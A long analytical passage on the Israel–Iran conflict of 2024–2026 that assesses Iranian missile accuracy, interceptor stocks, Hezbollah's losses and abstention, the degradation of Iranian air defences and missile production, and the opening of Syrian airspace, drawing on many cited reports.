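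Iran aimed mainly at military bases, several of them in the desert. A missile that misses a shelter at Nevatim by 800 metres hits sand, but the same error in Tel Aviv would put it in another street. Fetter and Wright attribute the low damage primarily to poor accuracy, conventional warheads, early warning and Iran's choice of targets, and say interceptors reduced it further. If Iran had aimed 180 working missiles at Tel Aviv and the defences had stopped 80 to 85 percent, 27 to 36 would have landed in or near the city. At the interception rate estimated for Nevatim, 63 would have. Each would have carried roughly half a tonne of explosives or more, and Iran could have repeated the attack the next night.

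Iran had good reason not to do this. As Brewer describes it, a cautious attack would probably fail, while a successful one might provoke a response Iran could not control. More accurate missiles would have given it a middle course, such as destroying aircraft on the ground without killing many civilians. With the missiles it had, Iran could either attack bases and do little damage or attack cities and risk a much larger war. Its missiles were therefore better suited to deterring an attack that threatened the regime's survival than to deterring the limited strikes Israel was carrying out in 2024.

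This could somewhat reassure an Israeli government, but less so if it was planning to attack the nuclear programme. Iran held back in 2024 partly because it still had a lot to lose. If Israel destroyed Iran's nuclear sites and killed its commanders, Iran would have less reason to hold back, and its retaliation could do much more damage than it did in April or October.

Israel's defence also required "an extraordinary level of cooperation", according to Panter's *Missile Defense*. American commanders coordinated it, Jordan shot down weapons crossing its airspace, and Britain and France contributed aircraft or intelligence. These countries helped even though Iran was responding to Israeli strikes, but they might have been less willing after an Israeli attack on Iran that Washington had opposed. The damage from Iranian retaliation therefore depended partly on whether Israel kept American support,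 since losing it could also mean losing part of the missile defence.

### The supply of interceptors

Israel and its allies stop ballistic missiles in layers. Israel's Arrow-3 and the American SM-3 hit them above the atmosphere. Arrow-2 and David's Sling try to hit descending missiles that get through. Israel's best-known system, Iron Dome, is for short-range rockets and cannot stop ballistic missiles.

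A video taken near Amman, Jordan, shows 18 Arrow-3 launches during the October attack, and the US Navy said it fired about a dozen interceptors. Arms Control Wonk estimates that these roughly 30 interceptors stopped at most 15 missiles, less than a tenth of the attack. The defenders may have fired two interceptors at each missile to improve their chances. Fetter and Wright calculate that if they did so throughout the defence, each interceptor had only a 55 to 60 percent chance of success. At 55 percent, both interceptors would miss about 20 percent of the time. Firing two at each of 180 missiles would require 360 interceptors.

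An Arrow-3 reportedly costs $2 million to $4 million, and an SM-3 costs $10 million to $12.5 million. At those prices, the interceptors fired above the atmosphere in October cost about $155 million to $220 million, at least three times the damage that Israelis claimed for. It is fairer to compare that cost with the damage the interceptors prevented, and by that standard the defence may well have been worth the money. Cost was a smaller problem than supply, because nobody could replace the interceptors quickly.

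Two weeks after the October attack, *Israel races to supply anti-missile shield* (Rathbone, 2024) reported that Israel faced a looming shortage of interceptors. The United States was sending a THAAD battery, which intercepts ballistic missiles, to help fill the gaps. The head of Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Arrow, said his company was working triple shifts and that it was "no secret that we need to replenish stocks", according to Ynetnews' *Israel faces 'severe shortage' of interceptor missiles, says report*. Dana Stroul, a former Pentagon official, warned in Globes' *Israel grapples with interceptor missile shortage* that the United States could not keep supplying both Israel and Ukraine at the same pace. She thought Israel's defences would be stretched if Iran and Hezbollah both responded to an Israeli attack.

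CSIS's *Did the U.S. Defense of Israel from Missile Attacks Meaningfully Deplete Its Interceptor Inventory?* calls the concern about SM-3 stocks somewhat overblown. But that judgement covers only one American interceptor, and Israel relied mostly on the Arrow, whose numbers it keeps secret. In the war of June 2025, most of the 500 or more missiles that Iran fired did no damage, but JINSA's *Shielded by Fire* reports that stopping them significantly reduced American and Israeli stocks. Israel also attacked launchers and missile bases during that war, and Arms Control Wonk suggests that the difficulties of October 2024 probably prompted this.

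### What Israel learned and what it destroyed

The attacks changed Israel's estimate of Iran's strength more than they changed the strength itself. Iran used up some 300 ballistic missiles in the two attacks. Its missiles had always been inaccurate, and its leaders had presumably always feared a larger war, but Israel now had evidence of both. On October 26, Israel also destroyed Iranian air defences and equipment for making missile fuel.

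American intelligence reached a similar view in early 2025, judging that the limited damage from the attacks "highlights the shortcomings of Iran's conventional military options" (quoted by Brewer). Iran's missiles could still do damage, but Iran had not found a way to use them that would make Israel stop.

Iranian officials seem to have known this. They said that the October attack was meant more to save face with their allies than to deter Israel. They also threatened to build a bomb far less often that autumn than in the spring, and Brewer infers that they thought such threats might invite an attack. Some hardliners drew the opposite conclusion. In *Iran Update, November 23, 2024*, Moore, Moorman and colleagues (2024) describe a cleric and a member of parliament arguing that Iran needed nuclear weapons for its security, which they interpret as implicitly admitting that the missile attacks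 had failed to restore deterrence.

Iran could correct some of the weaknesses the attacks had exposed. It had already made its missiles more reliable between April and October. The analyst at Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle suspected that many of the October missiles had overshot because of a badly executed manoeuvre meant to avoid interception, and that fixing it could bring the CEP down to around 400 metres. The analyst also noted that Iran had achieved 100 to 200 metres in strikes on Iraq, where nobody was jamming satellite navigation. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency, in its *2025 Annual Threat Assessment*, expected Iran to invest in more accurate and reliable missiles, and thought Israel would probably have to manage its stocks of interceptors in future attacks. If the Israeli government believed this, it had reason to expect that waiting would make Iranian retaliation more damaging.

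## Retaliation from Lebanon: Hezbollah's losses in 2024

Before September 2024, an Israeli government that wanted to attack Iran had more to fear from Hezbollah in Lebanon than from Iran's own missiles. Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles in its largest attack that year, while Israeli planners expected Hezbollah to fire thousands of rockets a day for weeks. A former military official says in Ilnai's *The untold story of the Iran war* (2025) that Hezbollah's presence at the fence gave Iran a border with Israel, while Israel had no equivalent. The Israeli military had concluded that bombing Iran's nuclear sites would delay an Iranian bomb by only a few years and draw Israel into a complex war with Hezbollah.

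### The arsenal and the forecasts

Estimates of Hezbollah's rocket and missile arsenal varied widely. CSIS's *The Coming Conflict with Hezbollah*, from early 2024, put it at 120,000 to 200,000, while USIP's *Hezbollah-Israel Attacks & Arsenals* cites a count of 75,000 by the Alma Center, an Israeli group that studies the country's northern borders. Estimates of its manpower were closer. CSIS gave Hezbollah about 30,000 active fighters and up to 20,000 reservists, and BICOM's *Hezbollah and Lebanon* gives 45,000 fighters, including reserves.

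The estimates differed partly because people counted different things. The news agency JNS breaks Alma's figure down into 65,000 rockets with ranges of up to 80 kilometres, 5,000 rockets and missiles with ranges of 80 to 120 kilometres, and 5,000 missiles with ranges of 200 to 700 kilometres. Alma counted some 150,000 mortar rounds separately. Tel Aviv is more than 100 kilometres from the Lebanese border, so most of the arsenal threatened only the north, but at least 5,000 missiles could reach the centre of the country.

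In August 2023, the Israeli security forces' scenario for a war with Hezbollah assumed 6,000 missiles in the first days and 1,500 to 2,000 a day after that. They expected about 500 civilian deaths, according to Israel Hayom's *In nightmare scenario, IDF tries to predict what flare-up with Hezbollah could look like* (2023). A three-year study at Reichman University, with contributions from more than 100 former officials and specialists, assumed 2,500 to 3,000 launches a day for about three weeks and thousands of casualties, according to CTech's *‘Fire and blood’*. Three weeks at 3,000 a day would have used 63,000 rockets, less than half of the roughly 150,000 that the researchers thought Hezbollah had. In mid-2024, The Jerusalem Post cited sources who thought Hezbollah might fire 8,000 a day at the start, because Hamas had fired 3,000 in four hours.

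As well as exposing Israel to more retaliation, a war of this kind would have made it harder for Israel to reach Iran. In the Reichman scenario, Hezbollah fires heavy missiles at runways and fighter hangars, and within days Israel runs out of David's Sling interceptors, which it also needs against Iranian missiles.

### From the border war to the ceasefire

Israel almost attacked Hezbollah at the start of the war. On October 11, 2023, Israeli intelligence believed that Hezbollah fighters were about to cross the border, and Israeli aircraft waited for orders to strike Lebanon. American officials told CSIS that President Biden and his advisers objected because they feared a regional war and doubted the intelligence.

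Hezbollah had started firing into Israel on October 8 in support of Hamas, but it limited its attacks. In the first year it launched more than 8,800 rockets, missiles and drones by USIP's count, or about 24 a day. Even so, by early 2024 the attacks had driven about 80,000 Israelis from their homes, while Israeli fire had displaced about 75,000 Lebanese. The Israeli government came under growing pressure to make the north safe again.

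On July 30, 2024, Israel killed Hezbollah's top military commander, Fuad Shukr, in Beirut. American officials still thought a full war would be a mistake. In The Times of Israel's *Top US official warns of ‘catastrophic consequences’ to war in Lebanon*, published about a week before Israel escalated, one official said that Israel could not simply destroy all of Hezbollah's missiles and might suffer heavily without achieving its goals.

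On September 17, thousands of Hezbollah's pagers exploded across Lebanon and Syria. Israel had hidden explosives in them before Hezbollah handed them out. Hundreds of walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Lebanon's government said that the explosions killed 42 people, at least 12 of them civilians, and injured about 4,000. A Hezbollah official said that the injuries took 1,500 fighters out of action. Netanyahu later said that Israel had planned the operation for October but brought it forward by three weeks after learning that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran for scanning (Ynet, *Iran was set to scan Hezbollah pagers*).

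Israel then attacked Hezbollah's leaders and rockets. On September 20, an air strike killed the commanders of Radwan, Hezbollah's elite force. On September 23, Israel began bombing launchers and rocket stores across Lebanon, including private homes where Hezbollah kept missiles. The bombing killed more than 800 people in about a week. Netanyahu said Israel destroyed most of the weapons within six or seven hours, while *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* estimates that Hezbollah lost about two thirds of its rockets and missiles over roughly two weeks. On September 27, Israeli jets dropped more than 80 bombs on an underground headquarters in Beirut and killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led Hezbollah since 1992.

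Israeli ground forces entered southern Lebanon on October 1, the same day that Iran launched its second missile attack. A ceasefire took effect on November 27. Hezbollah had insisted for more than a year that it would keep firing until Israel stopped fighting in Gaza, but it stopped while the fighting there continued. Carter (2024) notes in *Israel's Victory in Lebanon* that the agreement required Hezbollah to disarm in southern Lebanon and preserved Israel's right to defend itself against future threats. The agreement also called for every militia in the country to disarm.

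The war killed far fewer Israelis than American and Israeli intelligence had predicted. Before September, both had expected hundreds or even thousands of Israeli deaths, according to Magid in *US intel wrongly envisioned catastrophic outcome if IDF escalated against Hezbollah*. In about two months of heavy fighting, 57 Israeli soldiers and 21 civilians died.

### How much of the arsenal survived

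Most Israeli estimates put Hezbollah's rocket losses at 70 to 80 percent by the ceasefire. They differed much more on how many rockets remained, because they used different starting totals.

| Who made the estimate | Before the war | Left afterwards | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence minister Yoav Gallant and defence sources, October 2024 | about 50,000 rockets | about 10,000 | The Jerusalem Post |
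| Israeli military, November 2024 | over 44,000 short-range and about 5,000 medium-range rockets | about 10,000 short-range and under 1,000 medium-range | The Jerusalem Post |
| Israeli military, March 2026 | more than 150,000 rockets | about 30,000 in 2025 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Alma Center, March 2026 | about 75,000 rockets and missiles | about 25,000 before fighting resumed | i24NEWS |

Hezbollah had 10,000 rockets left if it lost 80 percent of 50,000, but 45,000 if it lost 70 percent of 150,000. In October 2024, defence sources explained part of this gap by saying that the total of 150,000 included mortar rounds and that Gallant was talking only about rockets. But in March 2026 the military described all 150,000 as rockets.

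Israel also seems to have overestimated the damage, and it was working from these optimistic estimates when it decided to attack Iran in 2025. Hezbollah entered the next war in March 2026, and at the end of that month the head of Israel's Northern Command, General Rafi Milo, admitted to a "gap" between what the army believed it had achieved in 2024 and what Hezbollah could still do. The Times of Israel's *IDF admits Israel overestimated damage to Hezbollah* reports that the army then raised its estimate to tens of thousands of rockets and hundreds of launchers. Some of those weapons may have been new. Phenomenal World's *Hezbollah's Gamble* (2026) describes how Hezbollah spent the year after the ceasefire rearming, even though it had lost its supply route through Syria.

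### Weapons, command and willingness to fight

Hezbollah could fire far fewer rockets than its remaining stock would suggest. According to the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, it fired an average of 44 rockets a day into Israel in November 2024, compared with pre-war forecasts of up to 1,500. If it still had a fifth of its rockets and a shortage of them had been its only problem, it might have fired about 300 a day. At 44 a day, a stock of 10,000 would have lasted more than seven months.

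Much of the remaining difference probably came from damage to Hezbollah's command. JNS reported that Gallant said in October that Hezbollah could no longer organise its remaining rockets into large volleys. Israel had killed many of its commanders, and the survivors were reluctant to use phones, pagers or radios. ISW also says that Hezbollah had to ration its munitions, so the low rate of fire was partly a choice. Commanders are easier to replace than thousands of missiles, but only if the organisation has time and can keep its new commanders hidden.

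Hezbollah's willingness to fight is harder to measure. It was limited even before September 2024, when the group still had nearly all its weapons and most of its leaders but fired about 24 projectiles a day. Iran wanted to keep Hezbollah in reserve, and CSIS thought at the time that the group also feared losing support in Lebanon. After the war, it had more reasons for caution. *The Silent Frontlines* (Mansour and Azizi, 2025) puts its losses at an estimated 3,800 to 4,000 fighters. Lebanon's economic collapse had also squeezed its finances. Israel kept bombing Hezbollah targets in Lebanon almost daily after the ceasefire, and Hezbollah did not retaliate.

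The effects of these changes multiply. To use invented numbers, if Hezbollah had a quarter of its rockets left, could launch them half as efficiently, and was half as likely to join a war, the damage Israel should expect from it would fall to a sixteenth of what it was. Israel did not need to be sure that Hezbollah would stay out, because Hezbollah could do much less harm even if it joined.

### Why Hezbollah stayed out in June 2025

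Hezbollah did not retaliate when Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, or after American bombers joined the attack. L'Orient Today's *Hezbollah ‘won’t launch its own retaliation’ for Israeli strikes on Iran* reported that a Hezbollah official told Reuters on June 13 that the group would not start an attack in response. Naim Qassem, Nasrallah's successor, declared his support for whatever Iran did to defend itself.

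People close to the events disagreed about whether Iran wanted Hezbollah's help. In Ghanem (2025), *Iran urged Hezbollah to stay out of war to ensure its survival*, a senior American official says that Tehran asked Hezbollah not to join, to preserve what was left of its strength. A source close to Hezbollah told Ghanem that Iran neither needed nor requested its help. Tal Beeri, in the Alma Center's *Why Didn’t Hezbollah Join Iran in the War Against Israel*, cites reports that Iranian military officials did press Hezbollah to join, but he thinks that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, never gave the religious order Hezbollah would have needed. These accounts can all be true if Iranian officials disagreed among themselves, and none of them describes Hezbollah refusing an order from Khamenei.

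According to Mansour and Azizi, whose Iranian sources knew about the internal discussions, Iran held its allies back because it hoped to keep the United States out of the war and its leaders did not think the regime was about to fall. Iran also feared that it could not control the fighting if its allies joined, because Israel had killed the men who coordinated them, including Nasrallah. In this account, Hezbollah's weakness affected Iran's decision as well as Hezbollah's own.

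Lebanese politics also discouraged Hezbollah from joining the war. The Lebanese army urged it to stay out. According to Oxford Analytica, the Lebanese press reported an informal agreement that it would do so on June 14, after French- and US-backed diplomatic efforts. Blanford (2025), in *Why Has Hezbollah Remained Silent in Israel’s War against Iran?*, adds that Hezbollah depends on Lebanon's Shia community, which had just lived through a ruinous war that Hezbollah had started on behalf of others. Beeri thinks this explanation is overrated, because many of the same people depend on Hezbollah for services and income.

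Blanford also doubts that Iran would have used Hezbollah even at full strength. He calls Hezbollah a "one-shot option" because a major war might have left it unable to rearm, and so to deter the next attack. If Israel's strikes set the nuclear programme back by a year or two without threatening the regime, Iran had good reason to save Hezbollah for something worse. Israel might therefore have been able to carry out such an attack years earlier without Hezbollah retaliating. But it could not have known this, and if it had guessed wrong, Hezbollah would have fired thousands of rockets a day.

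Hezbollah's inaction in June 2025 therefore does not show that it was unable to fight. Blanford thought it could still damage Israeli cities, and Beeri warned Israelis that it was a dangerous illusion to believe Hezbollah was deterred, as they had believed of Hamas before October 7. Hezbollah's entry into the war nine months later suggests that they were right about its capabilities.

### Whether Israel was clearing the way to Iran

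Israel's stated reason for escalating against Hezbollah in 2024 was to let northern residents return home, not to remove the main obstacle to attacking Iran. The security cabinet made their return an official goal of the war hours before the pagers exploded. Axios' *Biden's big Middle East fear comes true* (2024) reported that Israeli officials described their plan to the Americans as "de-escalation through escalation". They apparently hoped that heavier attacks would make Hezbollah stop firing. Israel may have had other aims it did not announce, but residents had been unable to go home for almost a year, and the ceasefire dealt with that problem.

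The timing also suggests that Israel was not following a plan to attack Iran. Israel detonated the pagers when it did because of the risk that Iran would discover the explosives, and Netanyahu said that the army still needed time to prepare for war in Lebanon. Israel had trained for years to strike nuclear sites, but an official told Ilnai that it did not begin planning the 2025 operation until October 2024, after Nasrallah's death. The official said that the military realised then that it had to prepare for a whole campaign in Iran.

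Later accounts make the two wars look more connected. In April 2025 Netanyahu said that killing Nasrallah "broke the axis", meaning Iran's alliance of armed groups. Israeli military intelligence also used the campaign in Lebanon as a model. Weeks after the September strikes, its officers began discussing how to kill Iran's military leaders in a single blow. Both facts are consistent with a government that saw an opportunity to attack Iran and then decided to take it. In November 2024, less than two months after Nasrallah's death, Netanyahu ordered preparations for an attack on Iran's nuclear programme.

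Some Israeli leaders may still have had Iran in mind in September, since the military had known for years that Hezbollah was an obstacle to attacking it. But the accounts from 2024 and 2025 don't show that Israel attacked Hezbollah to make it easier to strike Iran. CSIS's *Hezbollah’s Fall*, written in late 2024, predicted that Hezbollah's collapse would make Israel more likely to target Iran's nuclear sites, though it expected sabotage rather than air raids because Israel lacked bombs heavy enough for the deepest sites.

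The decision to escalate in Lebanon is also evidence about Israel's resolve. American officials told Magid that Israel had held off for months because it feared heavy losses as much as the Americans did, and that it still expected them when it went ahead in September. If so, its leaders had become willing to accept losses that had deterred them before, or had come to think that more was at stake after a year with the north half empty. They also had little time left to act, because Hezbollah was about to find the explosives.

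The officials who told Magid this had a reason to stress that Israel shared their fears, since their forecasts had just proved badly wrong. They also denied that American pressure had delayed the offensive. All Israel News' *US intelligence predicted a brutal, bloody war between Hezbollah and Israel* contrasts this denial with earlier reports that Washington objected to an attack in October 2023. Israel's leaders knew about the pagers, so they may have privately expected a better result than the formal assessments predicted. But nobody could have been confident that Hezbollah would lose its commanders, its communications and most of its rockets in two weeks. Israel's leaders still expected heavy losses when they attacked Iran's most powerful ally, and the attack made it much less dangerous for them to strike Iran later.

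## Access to the targets: Iran's air defences and the fall of Assad

After Hezbollah's defeat, Israel had less to fear from Lebanon if it attacked Iran. Israeli aircraft still had to fly about 1,500 kilometres to Tehran over other countries' territory and then get past Iran's air defences. Both became easier in late 2024. Israel damaged Iran's best air defences in October, and in December Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, Iran's closest ally among Arab rulers.

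### How a layered air defence works

Ground-based air defences combine two kinds of radar with missile launchers. Early-warning radars detect approaching aircraft over a wide area but usually cannot locate them precisely enough to aim a missile. A fire-control radar, also called an engagement radar, tracks individual targets precisely and guides missiles to them. This radar and its launchers form a battery. A country layers its defence by combining long-range batteries, such as the Russian S-300, with shorter-range ones that can shoot at whatever gets through.

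A battery typically has several launchers but only one fire-control radar. As Ganzeveld explains in *The Consequences of the IDF Strikes into Iran*, destroying that radar leaves the battery unable to track or engage targets, even if every launcher still works. Without an early-warning radar, the battery can still fire, but its own radar covers a smaller area, so the crew has less time to react.

Arms Control Wonk's *Iran's (Not So) Integrated Air Defenses at Natanz* describes the layered air defences around one of Iran's main enrichment sites. Two early-warning radars, apparently derived from an old Soviet design, had a range of about 200 kilometres. A Khordad-15, an Iranian-made battery whose radar could track targets at about 120 kilometres, was to the south, and launchers for the Tor, a Russian short-range system, were to the west. The S-300 battery near Isfahan also helped protect the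 site. An aircraft approaching at 900 kilometres an hour would cover the 80 kilometres between the two radar ranges in just over five minutes, and the early-warning crews had to tell the Khordad-15 battery where to look in that time. Their directions matter most against stealth aircraft, which a fire-control radar has trouble finding on its own.

Iran may not have had a quick way to pass on this information. In April 2025 it released a video that showed an air-defence command centre for 1.8 seconds. Analysts at the James Martin Center identified the radars on the screens by matching the map lines to Iran's air traffic zones. The early-warning radars and the missile batteries appeared on separate screens, and the S-300 did not appear at all, so the analysts concluded that Iran had linked its radars poorly. Breaking Defense's *Iran’s air defenses around Natanz nuclear site more ‘brittle’ than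 expected* (2025) reported this a month before the war. Such a short clip of one command centre is weak evidence about a whole country, but Natanz was so important to Iran that its defences were probably no worse than average.

### The strike near Isfahan

On April 19, 2024, Israel replied to Iran's first missile attack with a small strike on the S-300 battery near Isfahan. According to an American official, Israeli aircraft fired three missiles from outside Iran. Part of an Israeli air-launched missile was found south of Baghdad, which suggests the aircraft fired from Iraqi airspace. Iranian officials said their defences had shot down some drones and there was no damage.

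Satellite images contradicted them, showing damage to the battery's fire-control radar, but Arms Control Wonk's *Whither the Iranian S-300?* notes that the launchers and much of the support equipment were still intact. Iran soon put a different type of radar in the same place, which made the site look operational but could not do the same job.

The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel's leaders never seriously considered bombing nuclear sites that April, and disagreed even about this strike. In the war cabinet, former chief of staff Benny Gantz supported it and another former chief, Gadi Eisenkot, opposed it. Iran had bought four S-300 batteries, so losing one radar did not weaken its defences much. But Israel had shown that it could hit Iran's most advanced air-defence system from outside Iranian airspace.

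### The attack of October 26

Israel's reply to the second missile attack was much larger. In the early hours of October 26, about 100 aircraft took part in three waves of strikes on around 20 sites, mostly near Tehran and in western Iran. Just before, Israel hit several places in Syria and Iraq. *Iran Update, October 26, 2024* (Parry, Moore and colleagues, 2024) says these were probably radars and sensors that would have warned Iran of the attack. Unnamed Iranian sources told Israeli media that radar screens in Iran then "froze". Israel left the enrichment plants and oil facilities alone, as it had assured Washington it would.

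Israeli and Iranian accounts of the damage differed widely. Israeli sources told Axios that the attack had hit four S-300 batteries and 12 machines for mixing missile fuel (*Israel strike crippled Iran's missile production, sources say*, 2024). Two days later, Israeli defence sources said that Israel had destroyed all of Iran's long-range batteries and radars (Reddy, Moorman and colleagues, *Iran Update, October 28, 2024*, 2024). Iran's General Staff said that Israel had fired missiles with light warheads from Iraqi airspace and damaged several radars, some of which Iran had already repaired (Iran International, 2024).

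| Target | Israeli and American officials | Iranian officials | Outside analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-300 batteries | Three or four destroyed | Limited damage to "several radar systems" | Most S-300 sites empty afterwards |
| Early-warning radars near the Iraqi border | All long-range radars destroyed | Damaged, some repaired at once | Two sites damaged |
| Missile-fuel plants | 12 mixers destroyed, production crippled | No damage acknowledged | Mixing buildings destroyed |
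| Taleghan 2, a building at Parchin | Nuclear weapons research site destroyed | No damage acknowledged | Building destroyed, recent use uncertain |

Iran's statement was accurate about the border radars but left out the missile plants. The Associated Press' *Satellite images show damage from Israeli strikes* found damage at the Parchin and Khojir military bases near Tehran, which Iran had not mentioned. Iran also said that no Israeli aircraft had entered the country, while Israeli officials told CNN that some had.

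Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (*Taleghan 2*, 2024) identify Taleghan 2, one of the buildings destroyed at Parchin, as a former explosives test site from the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons programme of the early 2000s. It was not part of a missile plant. On the day of the attack, Israeli sources called the strike "symbolic" and said Iran had used the building in the past. Three weeks later, officials told Axios that Iran had recently been doing nuclear weapons research there. A Western government also told Albright and colleagues that it had evidence of such work.

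They think the building probably held equipment for making a very pure plastic explosive, which can set off the main explosive charge in a nuclear weapon. Plastic explosives also have ordinary military uses, so such equipment would not by itself prove that Iran was working on a bomb. The head of the IAEA said he had no information that nuclear material had been there, but this kind of work doesn't need any. Within ten days Iran had covered the ruins and put up screens around them, presumably to hide something. Even Netanyahu said the attack had damaged only part of the nuclear programme and had not stopped it.

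### The damage to missile production

Iran's newer missiles mostly burn solid fuel, which is made by mixing powdered fuel and an oxidiser with a binder, then pouring the mixture into a motor casing and heating it for days until it hardens. Large motors require planetary mixers, which Axios's Israeli sources said Iran could not make itself and would need at least a year to replace from China. A Saudi news site, quoted in Ynet's *Israel struck Iran’s solid-fuel missile plant, disrupting production for years*, reported that about 20 mixers had been destroyed and that the delay would be at least two years.

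Satellite images cannot show how many mixers Israel hit, because the mixers were indoors, but they do show which buildings it hit. According to Albright and colleagues, three of the four buildings attacked at Parchin were for mixing missile fuel. Parry and colleagues add that the images show no signs of secondary explosions, which is consistent with the buildings holding machines rather than stored weapons.

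It's much less clear how far production fell. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel said at the time that the attack had cut Iran's output from 14 new missiles a week to one, and that recovery would take one to two years. But in early June 2025 an American intelligence official estimated that Iran was making about 50 ballistic missiles a month, or nearly 12 a week. If both figures are right, Iran recovered almost completely in seven months, but Israel may have exaggerated the damage. Some of the 50 may have been liquid-fuelled missiles, which don't need these mixers, though Parkin, in *Always Be Casting*, thinks Iran made relatively few of those.

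Parkin estimated Iran's capacity by using satellite images to count the pits in which it pours and hardens the motors. If Iran has N pits and a motor spends T days in one, it can make at most

**N × 31/T**

motors in a 31-day month. With 44 pits and ten days per motor, the limit is 136. Parkin's preferred range goes up to 217, close to an Israeli estimate of about 240. Both figures are far above the American one, probably because they include a new production line at Shahroud, in north-eastern Iran, that the American estimate left out. Iran had begun building this line only in 2024, and the October attack left it largely untouched. Israel had therefore damaged the mixing stage while Iran was expanding the next one.

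More pits are little use without enough mixers. During the June war Israel bombed planetary mixers again, at one site on the night of June 15 and at another on June 21, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*. So Iran must have obtained new ones or kept some that Israel had missed in October. The October attack seems to have delayed Iran's missile production, but probably not for as long as Israeli officials said.

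### Whether Iran's air defences were destroyed

Commentators often say that Israel destroyed Iran's air defences in October 2024, which is closest to the truth for the S-300s. Lair (2025), in *Shallow Ramparts*, found little hard evidence that Israel had destroyed every battery, but most of the sites stood empty afterwards. Israel may have destroyed the launchers, or Iran may have moved them.

Some of Iran's S-300 launchers probably survived. In February 2025 Iran showed an S-300 firing a missile using an Iranian radar. After the June war, Arms Control Wonk found what looked like S-300 launchers near Tehran without the Russian radars designed for them, though the launchers may have been decoys. The evidence best fits Israel having disabled the batteries largely by hitting their radars. Iran could not easily buy replacements, because Russia needed its own S-300s for the war in Ukraine.

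Iran also had many other air defences, contrary to Israeli defence sources' claim in October that it was left with only short-range systems made in Iran. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* lists about 50 medium-range Mersad systems, at least 250 FM-80 and 29 Tor short-range systems, and unknown numbers of other Iranian-made systems such as the Khordad-15 going into the June war. It also lists 32 S-300s, which may be the launchers of the four original batteries. These figures do not show how many of the systems worked, and CSIS describes the network as a poorly connected mixture of Iranian, Soviet and Russian equipment.

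The Israeli military still behaved as though Iran had working air defences. In November 2024, within weeks of the attack, its intelligence and air force officers began listing people and equipment to target in order to paralyse and destroy those defences. Suppressing air defences was still one of Israel's aims on the first day of the June war, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update* (2025). Mossad teams attacked air-defence systems with drones and missiles from hidden bases inside Iran. A long-range battery can shoot at approaching aircraft but has little protection against a swarm of drones launched from nearby. Israel also killed the head of the Revolutionary Guard Corps' air defence command.

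Israel announced on the fourth day that it had air superiority, but it kept attacking batteries and radars. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's chronology records such attacks on most days up to June 22. Before American B-2 bombers flew to Fordow, Trump asked Netanyahu to clear a path for them through southern Iran. Axios' *At Trump's request, Israel cleared way for U.S. bombers in Iran* reports that the Americans supplied a list of air-defence systems and that Israel struck the area in the 48 hours before the raid.

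Iran did not shoot down any crewed Israeli aircraft in the war. One Israeli navigator claimed that Iran did not fire any surface-to-air missiles. That may be an exaggeration, since Iran did bring down an Israeli drone. But Lair noticed that videos from Iran showed anti-aircraft guns firing and no missiles.

Lair thinks the loss of the S-300s likely played a major role in this failure. But the surprise attack, the drones launched from inside Iran and the deaths of senior commanders would have damaged an intact network too. Iran's radars were also already poorly linked before October 2024. Israel might therefore have established air superiority without the October attack, though probably more slowly and at greater risk.

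The October attack also made Israel more confident that it could strike Iran's nuclear sites. Its air force had trained against the S-300 since at least 2007, but The Jerusalem Post reports that Israeli leaders had still worried about whether their aircraft could face these batteries long enough to hit enough of the sites. After October 26, they concluded that they could attack the sites almost at will. Israel had both seen and added to the weakness of Iran's air defences, much as it had with Iran's missiles. But the raid lasted only a few hours, so it did not test whether aircraft could return to the same areas day after day, as a campaign against the nuclear programme would require.

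Better access also gave Israel reason to expect less damage from retaliation. Once Israeli aircraft could stay over Iran, they could attack missile launchers coming out of their tunnels and then block the tunnel entrances. Lair notes that Iran never fired a salvo in June 2025 as large as the one of October 1, 2024, and that Israel and its allies found the smaller salvos easier to stop.

Aircraft that could reach a nuclear site could not necessarily destroy it. Iran was digging a new complex under a mountain near Natanz, probably too deep for even American bombs to reach. Arms Control Wonk argued a month before the war that Natanz might remain relatively secure even if an attacker eliminated its air defences.

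### The open route through Syria

Israeli aircraft flying to Iran have to cross Syria or one of its neighbours. Under Assad, Syria had Russian-made air defences, and Iran had radars and allied armed groups there. On November 27, 2024, the day the ceasefire in Lebanon took effect, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began an offensive in northern Syria. They entered Damascus on December 8, and Assad fled to Russia.

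After Assad fell, Israel began bombing the weapons his army had left behind. The Israeli military said it made about 480 strikes on military targets of all kinds in 48 hours, and later said it had destroyed 86 percent of Syria's air defences. Israeli officials said they wanted to keep the weapons away from hostile groups. *Middle power offensive air operations* (Layton, 2026) counts the operation, called Bashan Arrow, among the Israeli air force's large preplanned campaigns. If so, Israel had probably prepared for such an attack before Assad's fall gave it the opportunity.

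Israel had bombed targets in Syria for years before Assad fell, and on October 26, 2024, its aircraft fired at Iran from Syrian and Iraqi airspace. They had to deal with radars along the way, though, and the operation lasted only one night. By June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post, Israel had held complete air supremacy over Syria for months. It could now rely on the route for a long campaign.

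This probably helped most with refuelling. Tankers are large, slow and defenceless, so they have to keep away from working missile batteries. Syria's eastern border is about 500 kilometres from Israel, a third of the way to Tehran. A fighter that can refuel there instead of over Israel has more fuel for the rest of the journey, so it can carry heavier weapons or stay longer over Iran.

In 2012 one American analyst doubted that Israel could get more than one wave of aircraft to Iran. In the 12 days of the June war, Israel flew around 1,500 combat sorties and refuelled aircraft in the air more than 600 times, according to Foreign Affairs (2025). The total does not show how many refuellings took place over Syria, but a campaign so dependent on tankers clearly benefited from more safe airspace for them.

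Iran also lost some warning time. At 900 kilometres an hour, a fighter needs about 100 minutes to reach Tehran from Israel, and it spends roughly half an hour of that crossing Syria. A working radar in southern Syria could therefore give Iran up to half an hour more warning than one on Syria's eastern border. Israel had already attacked the radar network in Syria in October. Iran might have repaired it if Assad had stayed in power, but after his fall there was no friendly government in Damascus to allow the repairs.

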